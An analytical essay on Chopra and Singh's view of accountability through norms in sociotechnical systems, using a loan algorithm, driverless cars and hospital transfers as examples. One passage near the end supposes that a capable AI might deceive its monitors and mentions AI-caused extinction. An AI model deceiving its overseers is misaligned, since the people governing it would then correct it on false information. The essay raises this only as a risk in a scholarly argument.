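# Amit K. Chopra on accountability through norms instead of machine ethics

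## Amit Chopra's work and the ideas behind his argument

Amit K. Chopra is a computer scientist at Lancaster University in England. He works on multiagent systems, in which several programs interact on behalf of different people or organisations, and on ways to write down what those people and organisations may expect of one another. He and Munindar P. Singh of North Carolina State University have applied this work to the ethics of artificial intelligence. They argue that researchers should spend less effort building moral reasoning into individual machines and more on the rules and lines of accountability in the social arrangements where the machines operate.

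In *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, Chopra and Singh (2018) contrast their approach with machine ethics, which is research on building moral reasoning or constraints into individual artificial agents. Researchers in that field ask how an agent should choose, and they often study dilemmas such as a self-driving car that must harm either one person or five. Chopra and Singh call this "ethics in the small". They ask whether the whole system around the agent is ethical, which they call "ethics in the large". They argue that even judging a single agent requires answering this question, because whether an agent acts ethically depends on whether the system it acts in is ethical.

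### From a bookseller's promise to whole systems

Chopra came to the subject from business software. After an engineering degree and two years as a programmer in Pune, he moved to North Carolina State, where Singh supervised his doctorate. Chopra's dissertation, *Commitment Alignment* (2008), addresses the narrow problem of keeping two parties to a deal in agreement about what each owes the other, when computers that exchange messages over a network can easily end up with conflicting information about it.

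In the dissertation, a commitment is written C(x, y, r, u), which means that the debtor x commits to the creditor y to bring about u if r holds. In Chopra's running example, a bookseller called Bookie commits to sending a customer, Alice, a certain book if she pays $12. The commitment becomes unconditional when she pays, and Bookie discharges it by sending the book.

Suppose that Alice's payment crosses with a message from Bookie cancelling the offer. Alice sees the cancellation after paying and disregards it, while Bookie sees the payment after cancelling and considers it late. Alice infers that Bookie owes her a book, but Bookie does not infer this, although nobody has cheated and the network has lost no messages. Chopra calls the parties aligned if, whenever the creditor infers a commitment, the debtor infers it too. He does not require the reverse, because the problem arises when a creditor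 relies on a promise that the debtor does not recognise. He applies the test only when no message is in transit, since otherwise every payment still on its way would count as a disagreement.

One cause of misalignment is crossed messages, which Chopra attributes to autonomy because each party sends what it likes when it likes. Another is unequal knowledge. For example, Alice promises to meet Bob at the lake if the sky is clear at five, and Bob sees a clear sky but Alice, who is somewhere else, does not. The third is that parties interpret the same message differently, as when Alice thinks an "offer" is a promise and Bookie thinks no promise exists until she accepts. Chopra proves that neither crossed messages nor unequal knowledge leads to misalignment if the parties follow his rules for making, cancelling and transferring commitments and for passing on vital information. For differences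 of meaning, he gives a procedure that checks beforehand whether the parties' interfaces are compatible. The proofs assume a network that loses no messages and delivers each sender's messages to a given recipient in order.

Chopra was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Trento from January 2009 to September 2012, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. There he began to publish with Paolo Giorgini and John Mylopoulos on requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that determines what a system should do before it is built. Requirements engineers commonly start from stakeholders' goals, and the Trento papers of 2010 added commitments alongside those goals. In *Protos*, Chopra, Dalpiaz and colleagues (2014) criticised the habit of putting goals above interactions, because the participants in a large system may have no goal in common. By then Chopra was a lecturer at Lancaster,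 a post he took up in October 2012. He became a senior lecturer there in August 2016.

Chopra shares the wider position with Singh. In *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering*, Chopra and Singh (2012) argued that software engineers habitually specify a machine, but that no central machine governs what everyone does in a system of independent parties. They concluded that engineers should specify the interactions between the parties and leave each party to build or buy its own software. Chopra's 2022 overview, also titled *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering*, credits Singh with laying the foundations. Chopra's Lancaster University page lists joint publications with Singh ranging from a 2003 workshop paper to 2026 work on agents driven by language models.

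### Who can answer for what

The argument relies mainly on four terms. A *principal* is a person or organisation that acts for itself and that others can call to account. An *agent* is software, possibly with hardware, that acts on behalf of a principal. A *sociotechnical system* consists of principals, their agents, the technology they use and the norms that govern their dealings. A *norm* here means a legitimate expectation that one principal has of another under stated conditions. It concerns what the other ought to do, which may differ considerably from what people in the system usually do.

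Only principals are accountable. Chopra and Singh (2016), in *From Social Machines to Social Protocols*, observe that "a patient cannot sue a needle" but can sue the nurse or the needle's manufacturer. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, in *Regulated MAS* (2013), compare a software agent to an accountant who prepares a government filing. The business owner is subject to the regulations and bears the consequences, unless the accountant has broken the rules of accountancy. The comparison fails at that exception, because an accountant is a person with professional duties who can answer for some things directly, while a program, on this view, cannot answer for anything. If the program goes wrong, the accountable principal is its user, its maker, or both.

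This is why Chopra uses "autonomy" to mean the freedom of each principal to make its own decisions in a system that nobody controls from the centre, rather than a kind of intelligence. AI researchers usually call a machine autonomous if it can do complex tasks unsupervised. As Noriega and colleagues put it, an agent derives its autonomy from the principal it represents. A ten-line script that places orders for a shop therefore exercises the shop's autonomy as fully as a sophisticated planner would, and replacing the script with the planner shifts no accountability from the shop to the software.

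Chopra and Singh go further in the 2018 paper and equate being autonomous with being accountable. They say autonomy includes the ability to break a norm by doing something unexpected, and that it has no meaning without relationships to others that define its limits. This seems too strong as a general thesis, because a hermit decides freely and answers to no one. It is more modest and more plausible as a rule for designers that whoever gives a party freedom within a system should also settle who may ask that party for an explanation.

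They also explain where norms come from without relying on the internal workings of agents. Earlier designers of agent communication languages had defined a message's meaning largely by the beliefs and intentions of the agents involved. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* (1999), Singh objected that no one can uniformly determine the beliefs and intentions of independent agents built in different ways. In *Agent Communication Languages* (1998), Singh had already argued that meaning should instead rest on the social relations between the parties, because communication is public.

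In an example from the paper on social protocols, a parent, Alessia, registers her child Paul at a school. Her registration message commits her to producing Paul's immunisation records, or a physician's exemption, when the school asks. The commitment stands even if she sets up her software to ignore such requests, because it arose from the messages she exchanged in the role of parent. Neither her private intentions nor her program's internal state can cancel it.

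This approach is appealing when the agent is a learned model whose workings nobody can read, because the school can establish what Alessia owes without looking inside her software. But it requires the parties to agree on what each message means, and each of them to learn of the events that matter. The dissertation's example of a bookseller and a customer shows how easily that fails, even between two honest parties.

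### Four kinds of norm in a system of driverless cars

Chopra and Singh illustrate their norms with an imagined transport system of driverless vehicles. Its stakeholders include owners, passengers, the public, road authorities, insurers, manufacturers, garages and regulatory agencies. They care about comfort, privacy, economic sustainability, the safety of property and speed of travel. After deliberation, they agree on norms meant to promote these values. The values do not determine the norms, because people who care equally about privacy can still write different rules for it.

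Every norm has a direction. One principal holds the expectation and may demand an account, which the other has to give. In *Norms for Governance*, Singh (2015) calls this direction crucial for accountability. In *Custard*, a paper on a language for tracking norms in databases, Chopra and Singh (2016) set out the direction for each kind of norm. For the driverless cars, the directions are as follows.

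| Kind of norm | What it does | Example | Who answers to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | One principal undertakes to bring something about if a condition holds | The manufacturer commits to the owner to apply all mandated software updates | Manufacturer to owner |
| Authorization | One principal gives another access to a resource | The owner authorizes the manufacturer to apply updates that improve safety and performance | Owner to manufacturer |
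| Prohibition | One principal forbids another to do something | The regulatory agency prohibits the owner from operating a car without a certificate of roadworthiness | Owner to agency |
| Power | One principal enables another to change norms by declaration | The agency empowers the owner to override a safety shutdown by declaring an emergency | Agency to owner |

People can commit to a claim being true as well as to doing something. For example, a physician who exempts a child from immunisation commits to the claim that the child has a condition that makes the vaccine unsafe. If the claim is false, the physician has broken the commitment, even though it required no further action.

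The party that grants an authorization is accountable to the party that receives it. This may look odd, since people tend to think the recipient of a permission should answer for it, but Chopra and Singh reason that a permission is a privilege. If an owner authorizes updates, the manufacturer can count on that permission, and it is entitled to ask why if the owner then locks it out. A separate norm covers abuse of access. In the car system, the owner also authorizes the manufacturer to record operational information but prohibits it from passing the information to third parties without consent. If the manufacturer breaches that prohibition, it answers to the owner.

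A power lets its holder change the norms themselves, whereas an authorization gives access to a resource. The regulatory agency in the example has a power over the owner to mandate a software update. Once the agency uses it, the manufacturer's commitment to apply mandated updates covers the new update. In *Custard* a power cannot be violated, because using one only requires saying the right words under the right conditions. Other parties can still refuse to act on the result. If a patient uses a power to give a health coach access to medical records and the company storing the records refuses, the company has broken a commitment to the patient and has to explain that breach.

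### Rules that people can break and barriers that they cannot

All this assumes that principals can break norms. Noriega and colleagues remark that a constraint nobody could violate would look more like a law of physics than a norm. They adopt a distinction that Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot drew in 1993 between *regulation*, where a norm states what a party should do but leaves the party able to do otherwise, and *regimentation*, where technology makes violations impossible. A bank's computer can ensure that an account never goes into overdraft, but it cannot stop the customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds.

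The driverless-car system contains both. The agency prohibits the owner from operating an uncertified car, and the manufacturer commits to the agency to install a device that safely disables a car after more than an hour of operation without certification. For the first hour, the owner can still operate an uncertified car, but doing so violates the prohibition, and the agency may demand an explanation. After that, the device stops the car and the owner has no choice. The power to declare an emergency restores that choice, so an owner with an injured passenger can continue to the hospital.

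The barrier still relies on a norm. A manufacturer could break that norm by leaving the device out, but would then have to answer to the agency. The override is less well protected, because Chopra and Singh list no norm against declaring a false emergency and do not say whether a declaration also lifts the prohibition on driving uncertified. A working system would need to settle both points. Otherwise, an owner could bypass the device by lying and not have to answer to anyone for it.

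Chopra still prefers regulation. In his 2022 overview he writes that regimentation is generally neither possible nor desirable in a decentralised system, because the parties do not all act through one machine that could stop them and because some breaches do good. The paper on social protocols describes a physician who saves a child's life by exempting the child from immunisation because of a danger missing from the official list. The authorities may later add that danger to the list. The paper also describes appointment software that enforces first come, first served. A physician who wants to join the relief effort after a natural disaster can do so only by going around the software, which then holds no record of who owes whom an explanation.

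These examples work because the person breaking the rule has good judgement. When software decides, somebody has to supply that judgement. *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, a 2023 conference paper, states that responsible agents must respect norms but must also depart from them when blind obedience would lead to worse outcomes. Deciding when to depart requires an account of how an agent should choose, so the preference for breakable norms brings back part of the question that machine ethics started with. A principal can keep such decisions for itself, but only when the agent has time to ask.

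Regulation does not suit every danger. An explanation after a fatal crash does little for the people killed, which is presumably why the imagined car has a disabling device. Chopra and Singh accept that real systems need both kinds of control, and *Custard* assumes that access controls enforce authorizations automatically. They call striking the balance a crucial challenge, but the 2018 paper gives no rule for it.

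Stakeholders may get an outcome they did not want even when everyone complies with the norms. In the same example, the manufacturer might listen to passengers' conversations to target advertisements. This would violate none of the specified norms, because the manufacturer shares nothing with third parties, but the passengers would lose the privacy that the stakeholders set out to protect. Chopra and Singh leave such cases to governance, in which stakeholders monitor a system and revise its norms.

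## The loan algorithm: judging the system instead of the agent

In the driverless-car example, passengers could lose their privacy even if everyone complied with the norms. Chopra and Singh examine a similar failure more closely through the case of a lender whose algorithm turns down worthy Black applicants. The case comes from *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, two writers on the risks of advanced AI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that it could not have discriminated, because it hides applicants' race from the algorithm. Yet its approval rate for Black applicants has been falling steadily. In a test with ten genuine applicants whom a separate panel considered equally qualified, the algorithm accepts the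 white applicants and rejects the Black ones.

The algorithm may be using the addresses of people who were born in poor areas or once lived in them. An auditor could discover this in a decision tree, but perhaps not in a complicated neural network. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that algorithms taking over social tasks need to be transparent and predictable, and that people should be able to find out who is responsible when one fails.

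Chopra and Singh continue the story from the regulator's side. They call the lender Finn, its algorithm Algo and the regulator HUD, the initials of the US housing department. HUD finds the outcomes questionable and calls Finn to account. It absolves Finn after establishing that Finn used no criterion related to ethnicity, broke no fair-lending norm, did not foresee the outcomes and was not negligent.

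If HUD considers the outcomes acceptable, Finn can keep using Algo. If HUD remains unsure, it can propose a norm that commits lenders to monitor their outcomes and report every quarter. If it considers the outcomes unacceptable, it can also change the non-discrimination norms to close the loophole, and Finn must then modify Algo or risk breaking the new norms.

Finn is accountable throughout, because it is the principal bound by the lending norms, but it is not to blame. Chopra and Singh treat blame as closer to a punishment, which may or may not follow once a principal has given its account. In practice, this distinction means that a regulator can demand an explanation without first proving wrongdoing, and a lender cannot avoid the demand by pointing to its software.

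The case depends on how the norms are worded. Chopra and Singh say the outcomes go against non-discrimination norms that are already law, but also that Finn broke no norm. Both can be true only if the law restricts the criteria lenders use but not the results. If it also prohibited unjustified racial disparities in results, HUD would have found a violation.

Chopra and Singh also do not return to the applicant who sued. The new norms protect later applicants, but this one still has no mortgage and no remedy. Every norm in their framework is directed from one party to another, so they could have added a commitment from Finn to applicants to review disputed rejections, but they did not.

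HUD can detect the bias without looking inside Algo, for example by repeating the test with equally qualified applicants. Finn has a harder task, because it must either find the cause of the pattern or retrain the algorithm and test it again. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's case for transparency therefore still holds after the regulator has acted.

### Why not build in better morals?

Chopra and Singh doubt that an engineer could prevent the bias by giving Algo moral judgement. The engineer would first have to choose a morality, and centuries of philosophy have produced no agreed one. They cite Amartya Sen's discussion of utilitarianism, egalitarianism and libertarianism, which are all useful but incompatible. Even if people agreed on a principle, no agent could compute all the consequences of an action, and it is not clear what would count as harm.

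They also doubt that researchers learn much from dilemmas in which every option is bad. Moral decisions depend heavily on context, and they call surveys of opinion about such dilemmas "little more than parlor games". They point out that driving schools drill pupils in mundane norms, such as keeping both hands on the wheel and staying off the phone, rather than teaching grand ethical dilemmas.

Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, gives a more precise reason for this doubt, using a list by the legal scholar Barbara Fried. In a typical trolley problem, an individual makes a single decision, the outcome follows almost at once, everyone knows the consequences in advance, and the reasoning does not extend to more numerous and varied cases. The loan case differs on every count: an institution makes many decisions, the bias may start with where an applicant was born,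 nobody foresees the bias, and a new norm would apply to every lender.

Chopra and Singh add that the fault sometimes lies in the system. In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean steals a loaf of bread to feed his sister's family. If stealing is wrong and letting them starve is also wrong, he has no ethical option. Chopra and Singh decline to judge him and instead fault the French society of the novel for putting him in that position.

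This is a good reason to reform a society, but it does not help Valjean decide what to do that evening. Not every dilemma comes from a badly designed system, either. *Engineering Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Singh's slides on joint work with Ajmeri and Chopra, lists Valjean's theft alongside the trolley problem, falsifying preexisting medical conditions and speeding to a hospital. A country could remove the reason for lying about medical conditions by insuring everyone, but people would still have emergencies after any reform.

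### What the criticised researchers were trying to do

Chopra and Singh's criticism fits some of their targets better than others. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys of US residents. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people did not want to own such a car. When participants in another survey imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying was 19 on a 100-point scale for a car that minimised casualties, and 50 for one that protected its passengers. In the last survey, the median was 21 if the government required cars to minimise casualties and 59 if it did not.

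Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a regulation might lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars. This conclusion involves buyers, manufacturers and governments, so it is as much about a sociotechnical system as about an agent. The parlour-game criticism is stronger when applied to people's answers to trolley problems. In *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020) cite an experiment in which people's answers to hypothetical trolley problems did not predict what they did when facing a real choice.

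In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) wanted a general method instead of separate rules for each application, such as driverless cars or matching kidney donors with patients. They proposed two approaches that could complement each other. One extends game theory so that a player's past actions matter morally. In the "trust game", for example, one player gives up money, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to return. A purely selfish second player would return nothing, but people usually return some, probably because many feel that keeping everything would be wrong. The other approach trains a program on human judgements about moral dilemmas.

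Conitzer and colleagues do not need philosophers to agree, because their program can combine different people's values, for instance by holding a vote among models of those values. Chopra and Singh also suggest voting, but they would have stakeholders vote on norms. The advantage of their version is that the stakeholders know what they are voting on and can change their minds later.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, built an agent that follows a given ethical policy and proved that it chooses the plan it believes is the most ethical available. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics*, explain the example of an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its policy ranks harming people as worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. The possible landing sites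 are a field with power lines, a field with people in it, an empty road and an empty field. The researchers checked every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available. The proof does not depend on an agreed morality, because the policy is an input. It leaves open who should choose the policy, and Chopra and Singh want researchers to study that question.

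Chopra and Singh are least fair to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They attribute to the pair the principle that "any action that causes no harm to humans is permitted", and object that no agent could compute whether it had caused harm. The closest passage in the preprint of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter is about how engineers might specify safe behaviour for an AI that works in situations they cannot foresee. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that the AI would have to extrapolate the distant consequences of its actions, and they recognise this difficulty as a problem that engineers will have to solve.

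### What makes a system ethical

Under Chopra and Singh's Definition 1, a system S is ethical at time t, from the point of view of a set of values V, exactly when its outcomes align with V at t. They define outcomes as the state of the system as represented by the events that have occurred. The lending system fails this test if V is equal treatment of equally qualified applicants, even though nobody in it broke a norm, but it may pass if V is only the lender's profit.

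Chopra and Singh do not say how to measure alignment, and the loan case shows why this matters. A falling approval rate for Black applicants might result from a change in who applies. The test with equally qualified applicants rules out that explanation, but it uses only ten applicants and does not explain why some groups have fewer qualified applicants. A regulator who relies on approval rates could condemn a system that passes the test. Stakeholders who agree on fair lending as a value may therefore still disagree about whether a system lends fairly. Chopra and Singh hope for tools that show stakeholders the "distance" between norms and outcomes and connect outcomes to values, but they leave these for future research.

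Timing is another difficulty. Suppose a lender writes an openly racist rule into its software and no Black applicant has applied yet. No unfair outcome has occurred, so the system counts as ethical. Chopra and Singh could avoid this result by also counting the outcomes a system is likely to produce, and they do say that norms should guide "likely outcomes". Someone would then have to predict the effects of the norms, which is easier than predicting every consequence of every action but is the same kind of task.

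The choice of V raises the largest problem. Chopra and Singh allow V to be the system's own values, and a slaveholding society may produce exactly the outcomes that its masters value. Such a society passes by its own values if only the masters are stakeholders, but fails if enslaved people are stakeholders too. Chopra and Singh tell designers to ask whether they have identified and engaged all potential stakeholders, but they give no rule for deciding who is one.

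Chopra and Singh also reply that V can come from a different system. An outsider can use the values of a free society to call the slaveholding one unethical. But the slaveholders can also use their own values to call the free society unethical. Chopra and Singh accept that two systems may each be ethical by their own values and unethical by the other's, and Definition 1 offers no way to decide which is right.

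Bostrom and Yudkowsky consider a related problem by imagining that Archimedes had built a long-lasting AI with the fixed moral code of ancient Greece, which accepted slavery. They want an AI that could recognise later ethics as progress and not merely as change. Chopra and Singh also want ethics to be able to change, and mention slavery and women's rights as areas where norms have changed. Governance makes such changes possible, but under Definition 1 a change is an improvement only relative to values that someone has already chosen.

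Singh later looked to consent as a source of legitimacy. In his 2022 paper, he says anyone an action might harm should ideally consent to it. He also reports Hanna Pitkin's criticism of John Locke, who counted simply living in a country as tacit consent to its government. On Locke's view, people who refuse consent are governed just like those who give it. Pitkin thought people should instead evaluate the moral nature of the government, which again requires a moral standard.

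Chopra and Singh call a system's norms its ethics "for all practical purposes," but they judge whether the system is ethical by its outcomes. These positions are consistent if they apply to different decisions. Finn uses the norms to decide what to do today, while HUD and the other stakeholders use the outcomes to decide whether to keep those norms. It remains unclear how to judge Finn's past conduct. If an agent's ethics depends on its system's, as Chopra and Singh argue, Finn's lending seems to have been unethical even though Finn did nothing blameworthy.

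Letting stakeholders approve the norms does not guarantee good results either. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart-home program that was meant to turn on the lights and evacuate people if there was a fire at night. It followed the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as a means to a good one. The designers had given turning on the lights a small negative value because it uses electricity. People needed the lights to see their way out, so the program treated the lights as a bad means to a good end and ruled out the evacuation. Dennis and Fisher argue that stakeholders could easily have approved this design without noticing the flaw. Stakeholders could also overlook a flaw in a system's norms. Murukannaiah and colleagues therefore propose formal checks and simulations of a system's specification.

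### How ethical principles came back

Murukannaiah and colleagues, who include Singh and cite the 2018 paper, later returned to the principles that Chopra and Singh hoped to avoid. They give each system an "ethical posture" towards its stakeholders' preferences. A utilitarian posture maximises total welfare, and an egalitarian one minimises disparities. In the loan case, a utilitarian regulator might accept a lending rule that makes Black applicants worse off if others gain enough, while an egalitarian regulator would object.

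Woodgate and Ajmeri's *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (2022) also builds on the 2018 paper. They reviewed 60 papers and identified twelve main ethical principles that could help when stakeholders' values differ or norms conflict. Their *Macro Ethics for Governing Equitable Sociotechnical Systems* (2022) proposes building such principles into reasoning about these conflicts. Principles therefore still conflict after the move from the agent to the system, but more of the affected people can take part in the process of choosing between them.

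Individual agents still need some ethics because they remain free to break norms. Chopra and Singh suggest that stakeholders may later turn a useful breach into a new norm, but the agent that first commits the breach has to weigh the harms without that guidance, much as Dennis and colleagues' aircraft does when it chooses where to land.

Singh's 2022 paper accepts this by dividing the problem in two. Designers have to specify both a system that minimises unethical outcomes and agents that respect its norms and their stakeholders' values. Murukannaiah and colleagues give an example of specifying such an agent. Charlie, who is visually impaired, values safety over privacy when he travels, so his agent photographs his surroundings and shares the pictures with his friends. It doesn't need to do this when a trusted friend is with him. A norm could cover this case, but nobody can write one for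 every such situation.

In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) tested the effect of giving agents an ethics module. Four simulated agents foraged for berries, which they could eat or throw to one another. The module rewarded an agent for improving the position of the worst-off agent and penalised it for passing up a chance to do so. Groups with the module were fairer, had higher total welfare and survived longer than groups without it. The worst-off agent also did better, which is unsurprising because the module rewards that. The researchers did, however, reduce other rewards to make the comparison fairer.

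In this experiment, a "norm" is a behaviour that at least 90% of the agents adopt, so it describes only what they usually do. The result still matters for Chopra and Singh, because they allow stakeholders to turn common behaviour into binding norms. If selfish agents have developed habits that exploit some of the group, governance could make those habits binding.

### Institutions or aligned models?

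AI safety researchers similarly disagree about whether to focus on a model's own goals or on the institutions around it. Chopra and Singh do not use the term "AI safety" in the 2018 paper, but they favour the focus on institutions, and some recent work reaches similar conclusions. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes extending alignment from the model to the system by designing roles, incentives and accountability for AI agents. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) draws seven design principles from political economy, social epistemology and organisational theory, arguing that the alignment of interacting agents will depend partly on their institutions.

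These proposals differ from Chopra and Singh's in whom the norms govern. *Institutional AI* places normative constraints on the AI agents themselves and aims to make them behave as their human modellers prefer. For Chopra and Singh, norms bind people and organisations, whose preferences may conflict. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* is closer to their concern with governance. It warns that institutions can improve collective performance without serving desirable purposes, and therefore calls for legitimate human authority over objectives and acceptable risks.

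The loan case supports the institutional side. Algo may have done exactly what Finn built it to do, and the harm appeared only in the pattern of its decisions across society. Aligning Algo more closely with Finn's wishes would not have helped. Murukannaiah and colleagues point out that an agent can correctly follow an unethical instruction.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the main reason to work on the model as well as its governance. Unlike the designers of a nuclear reactor, who can list what might go wrong inside it, the designers of a general AI cannot list the situations it will meet, so they need to verify what it is trying to do. In the governance that Chopra and Singh propose, stakeholders revise norms in response to outcomes, which works best when they can observe the harm and survive it. HUD could change the lending norms after some applicants had lost their mortgages. A capable AI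 might deceive its monitors, a danger that *Institutional AI* also recognises, and the stakeholders would then be revising their norms on false information. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also consider the possibility of a superintelligent AI causing human extinction, which would leave no stakeholders to revise the norms.

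## Hospital transfers: who must answer to whom

In the lending case, nobody doubted that Finn had to answer to HUD. In many organisations, people are less sure who owes what to whom, and a problem can persist because each department thinks another is responsible for it. Chopra and Singh examined one such case in *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems* (2021), a hospital whose departments get in one another's way when they transfer patients. They had proposed somewhat different repairs for the same hospital in *The Thing Itself Speaks* (2014).

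### From an expectation to a requirement

People who meet regularly may expect the last person out of the room to switch off the lights. While this is only a convention, someone who forgets owes nobody an explanation. If the group declares it a rule, it becomes what Chopra and Singh call an accountability requirement, and whoever leaves last has to answer for the lights. The expected behaviour is the same, but the group now recognises the expectation as legitimate, which gives its members standing to complain.

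An accountability requirement has five parts: the account-giver, who must answer; the account-taker, who may demand the answer; the condition under which the requirement applies; the consequent, which is what the account-giver must then answer for; and the organisation in which the requirement holds. For example, a buyer who has accepted a price and received the item is accountable to the seller for paying. Principals join an organisation by taking on a role and accepting its requirements. The organisation may hear complaints, expel members or pass a complaint to a wider organisation. It is itself a principal, so a hospital can be accountable to its own nurses.

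Requirements engineers drew diagrams of which actors depend on which others. In 2014, Chopra and Singh objected that dependence does not determine who is accountable to whom. A meeting organiser depends on a participant to attend, but a participant who never agreed to come owes no explanation for staying away. The organiser may have to explain the absence to someone else, such as an important guest who expects to meet that participant. The diagrams can also show people depending on scheduling software, which cannot be held accountable.

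### Ten problems in one hospital

The hospital case comes from *Challenges to inter-departmental coordination of patient transfers*. Abraham and Reddy (2010) observed and interviewed staff at an academic hospital with 501 beds and about 50,000 emergency visits a year. The case concerns transfers from the Emergency department to Neurosciences, for which a third department, Inpatient Access, assigned the beds.

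Officially, a transfer begins when a physician enters an order in the medical record software. Inpatient Access chooses a bed with a bed-tracking system and pages the charge nurse in Neurosciences, who runs the ward during that shift. If Neurosciences confirms the bed, Inpatient Access pages the charge nurse in Emergency. That nurse reports on the patient to Neurosciences, and Emergency then moves the patient. Chopra and Singh list ten ways this procedure goes wrong and propose a repair for each.

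| Problem | Repair proposed in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Inpatient Access alone assigns beds, so clinical staff feel powerless and inappropriate transfers follow | Inpatient Access commits to both departments to respect their reasonable constraints |
| Emergency wants to move patients quickly, but inpatient departments put care before speed | The hospital commits to the patient to provide adequate care, and each department commits to the hospital to provide it |
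| Patients often arrive from Emergency with incomplete lab work | Emergency commits to the patient to complete it, and staff may decline excess work |
| Patients wait for hours because Neurosciences is not ready to take the handover report | Neurosciences authorizes Emergency to upload the report |
| By the time of the handover, the Emergency nurse has forgotten important details | Emergency commits to Neurosciences to upload the report promptly |
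| Departments fail to report free beds | Neurosciences commits to the hospital to report a bed as soon as it is free |
| Emergency hides transfers from Inpatient Access, which would otherwise mark beds as dirty and needing immediate cleaning | Both departments commit to notifying Inpatient Access |
| Every department can see the bed data, which leads to disputes with Inpatient Access | Everyone in the hospital commits to acting in the patient's best interests |
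| Emergency uses the bed data to send patients to Neurosciences unannounced | Both departments commit to notifying Inpatient Access |
| The record software does not alert nurses to transfer orders | The IT operator commits to the hospital to notify departments |

Staff have incentives to falsify information about beds or to send patients unannounced, and either can put patients at risk. Chopra and Singh consider both ethical failures as well as process errors.

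### Lab work, handovers and hidden beds

The lab work was incomplete partly because the departments disagreed about whose job it was. Neurosciences complained that patients arrived poorly looked after, while the Emergency charge nurse did not think this was Emergency's responsibility. In 2014, Chopra and Singh wanted Emergency to commit to the receiving departments to provide a complete patient report. In 2021, they had Emergency commit to the patient instead. They say Abraham and Reddy treat the patient as an object of the departments' interactions, whereas in an accountability model the patient is a principal like the others.

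The drawback of this change is that someone who has just come through Emergency may be in no state to notice a missing blood test. The nurses in Neurosciences would notice, but the 2021 repair gives them no standing of their own to ask Emergency about it. The hospital could solve this by adopting both commitments.

Overwork is a legitimate reason for incomplete lab work, so the 2021 repair also has the hospital empower employees to decline assignments beyond their capacity. An overloaded nurse who declines breaks no norm, but Emergency still owes the patient the lab work and must either find someone else or explain why it could not. If the reason is that the hospital employs too few nurses, the hospital must answer for that, because it owes the patient adequate care. Under these norms, whoever sets staffing levels is therefore accountable for the shortage, though the norms do not resolve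 it.

Someone also has to decide how much work is too much. Chopra and Singh imagine that the hospital would have negotiated this limit with a union or a labour board. If the hospital alone decided which expectations were legitimate, it could set the limit wherever it liked.

Handovers are delayed when the Emergency nurse has to wait until the Neurosciences nurse can take the report, and the patient waits too. The repair for this relies more on technology. Neurosciences authorizes Emergency to upload the report electronically at any time, and Emergency commits to uploading reports promptly. If Emergency cannot upload a report, Neurosciences has to explain why, because it granted the authorization.

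Much of the benefit would come from the software, since a nurse who can upload a report does not have to wait for a colleague. The norms add someone to complain to when the arrangement fails. But none of the ten repairs commits Neurosciences to read the report before the patient arrives. In 2014, Chopra and Singh suspected that a shortage of resources caused the delays, and wanted electronic reports partly to give the hospital a record of the problem.

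Hidden beds are the hardest of the three problems because the people who should report a free bed have reasons not to. Nurses near the end of a shift wanted to avoid an hour of cumbersome work, and charge nurses withheld information after disputes about bed assignments. In the 2014 version, nurses commit to the hospital to update the information as soon as a bed is free. The 2021 version makes Neurosciences accountable instead, which seems fairer because a department, unlike a single nurse, can rearrange shifts.

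But the hospital can ask why Neurosciences hid a bed only if it knows the bed was free, and it normally learns this from Neurosciences. Chopra and Singh say both parties ought to be able to observe whatever a requirement refers to, so the hospital would need separate evidence, such as the times patients left. Emergency, whose patients are waiting for the bed, also has no standing under this commitment. This is odd, because Chopra and Singh criticise hierarchies for neglecting dealings between departments, yet here they make one department answer only to the organisation above it.

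Chopra and Singh applied their model to a published study and did not try the repairs in the hospital, so nobody knows whether staff would have reported more beds. They claim only that the model clarifies what people expect of one another and helps an organisation analyse its problems. They say it does not ensure compliance, because "one cannot force autonomous principals to fulfill their requirements".

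That claim is plausible. Chopra and Singh pointed out in 2014 that a diagram of the official procedure does not show what happens if Neurosciences refuses the bed, or who has to answer if a physician orders a transfer and the patient never moves. Their own list covers the second case only in general terms, through the hospital's duty to provide adequate care. Abraham and Reddy concluded instead from the fieldwork that information systems should support the people who mediate between departments, and help departments balance their goals and set priorities for resources together. Departments would still need such help under Chopra and Singh's norms, because two departments that both owe good care can disagree about who gets the last bed.

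### Accountability without a culprit or a penalty

Chopra and Singh reject two senses in which computer scientists often use "accountability": the ability to trace an action to whoever performed it, and the prospect of punishment.

Chopra and Singh argue that tracing who caused a harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. In their example, a nurse leaks a patient's records. The patient can hold the hospital accountable without knowing which nurse did it, because the hospital was expected to keep the records private. Finding the nurse would not establish who owes the patient an explanation. In 2014, they also wrote that a customer may hold a network provider accountable for a lost connection even if an outside attacker caused it.

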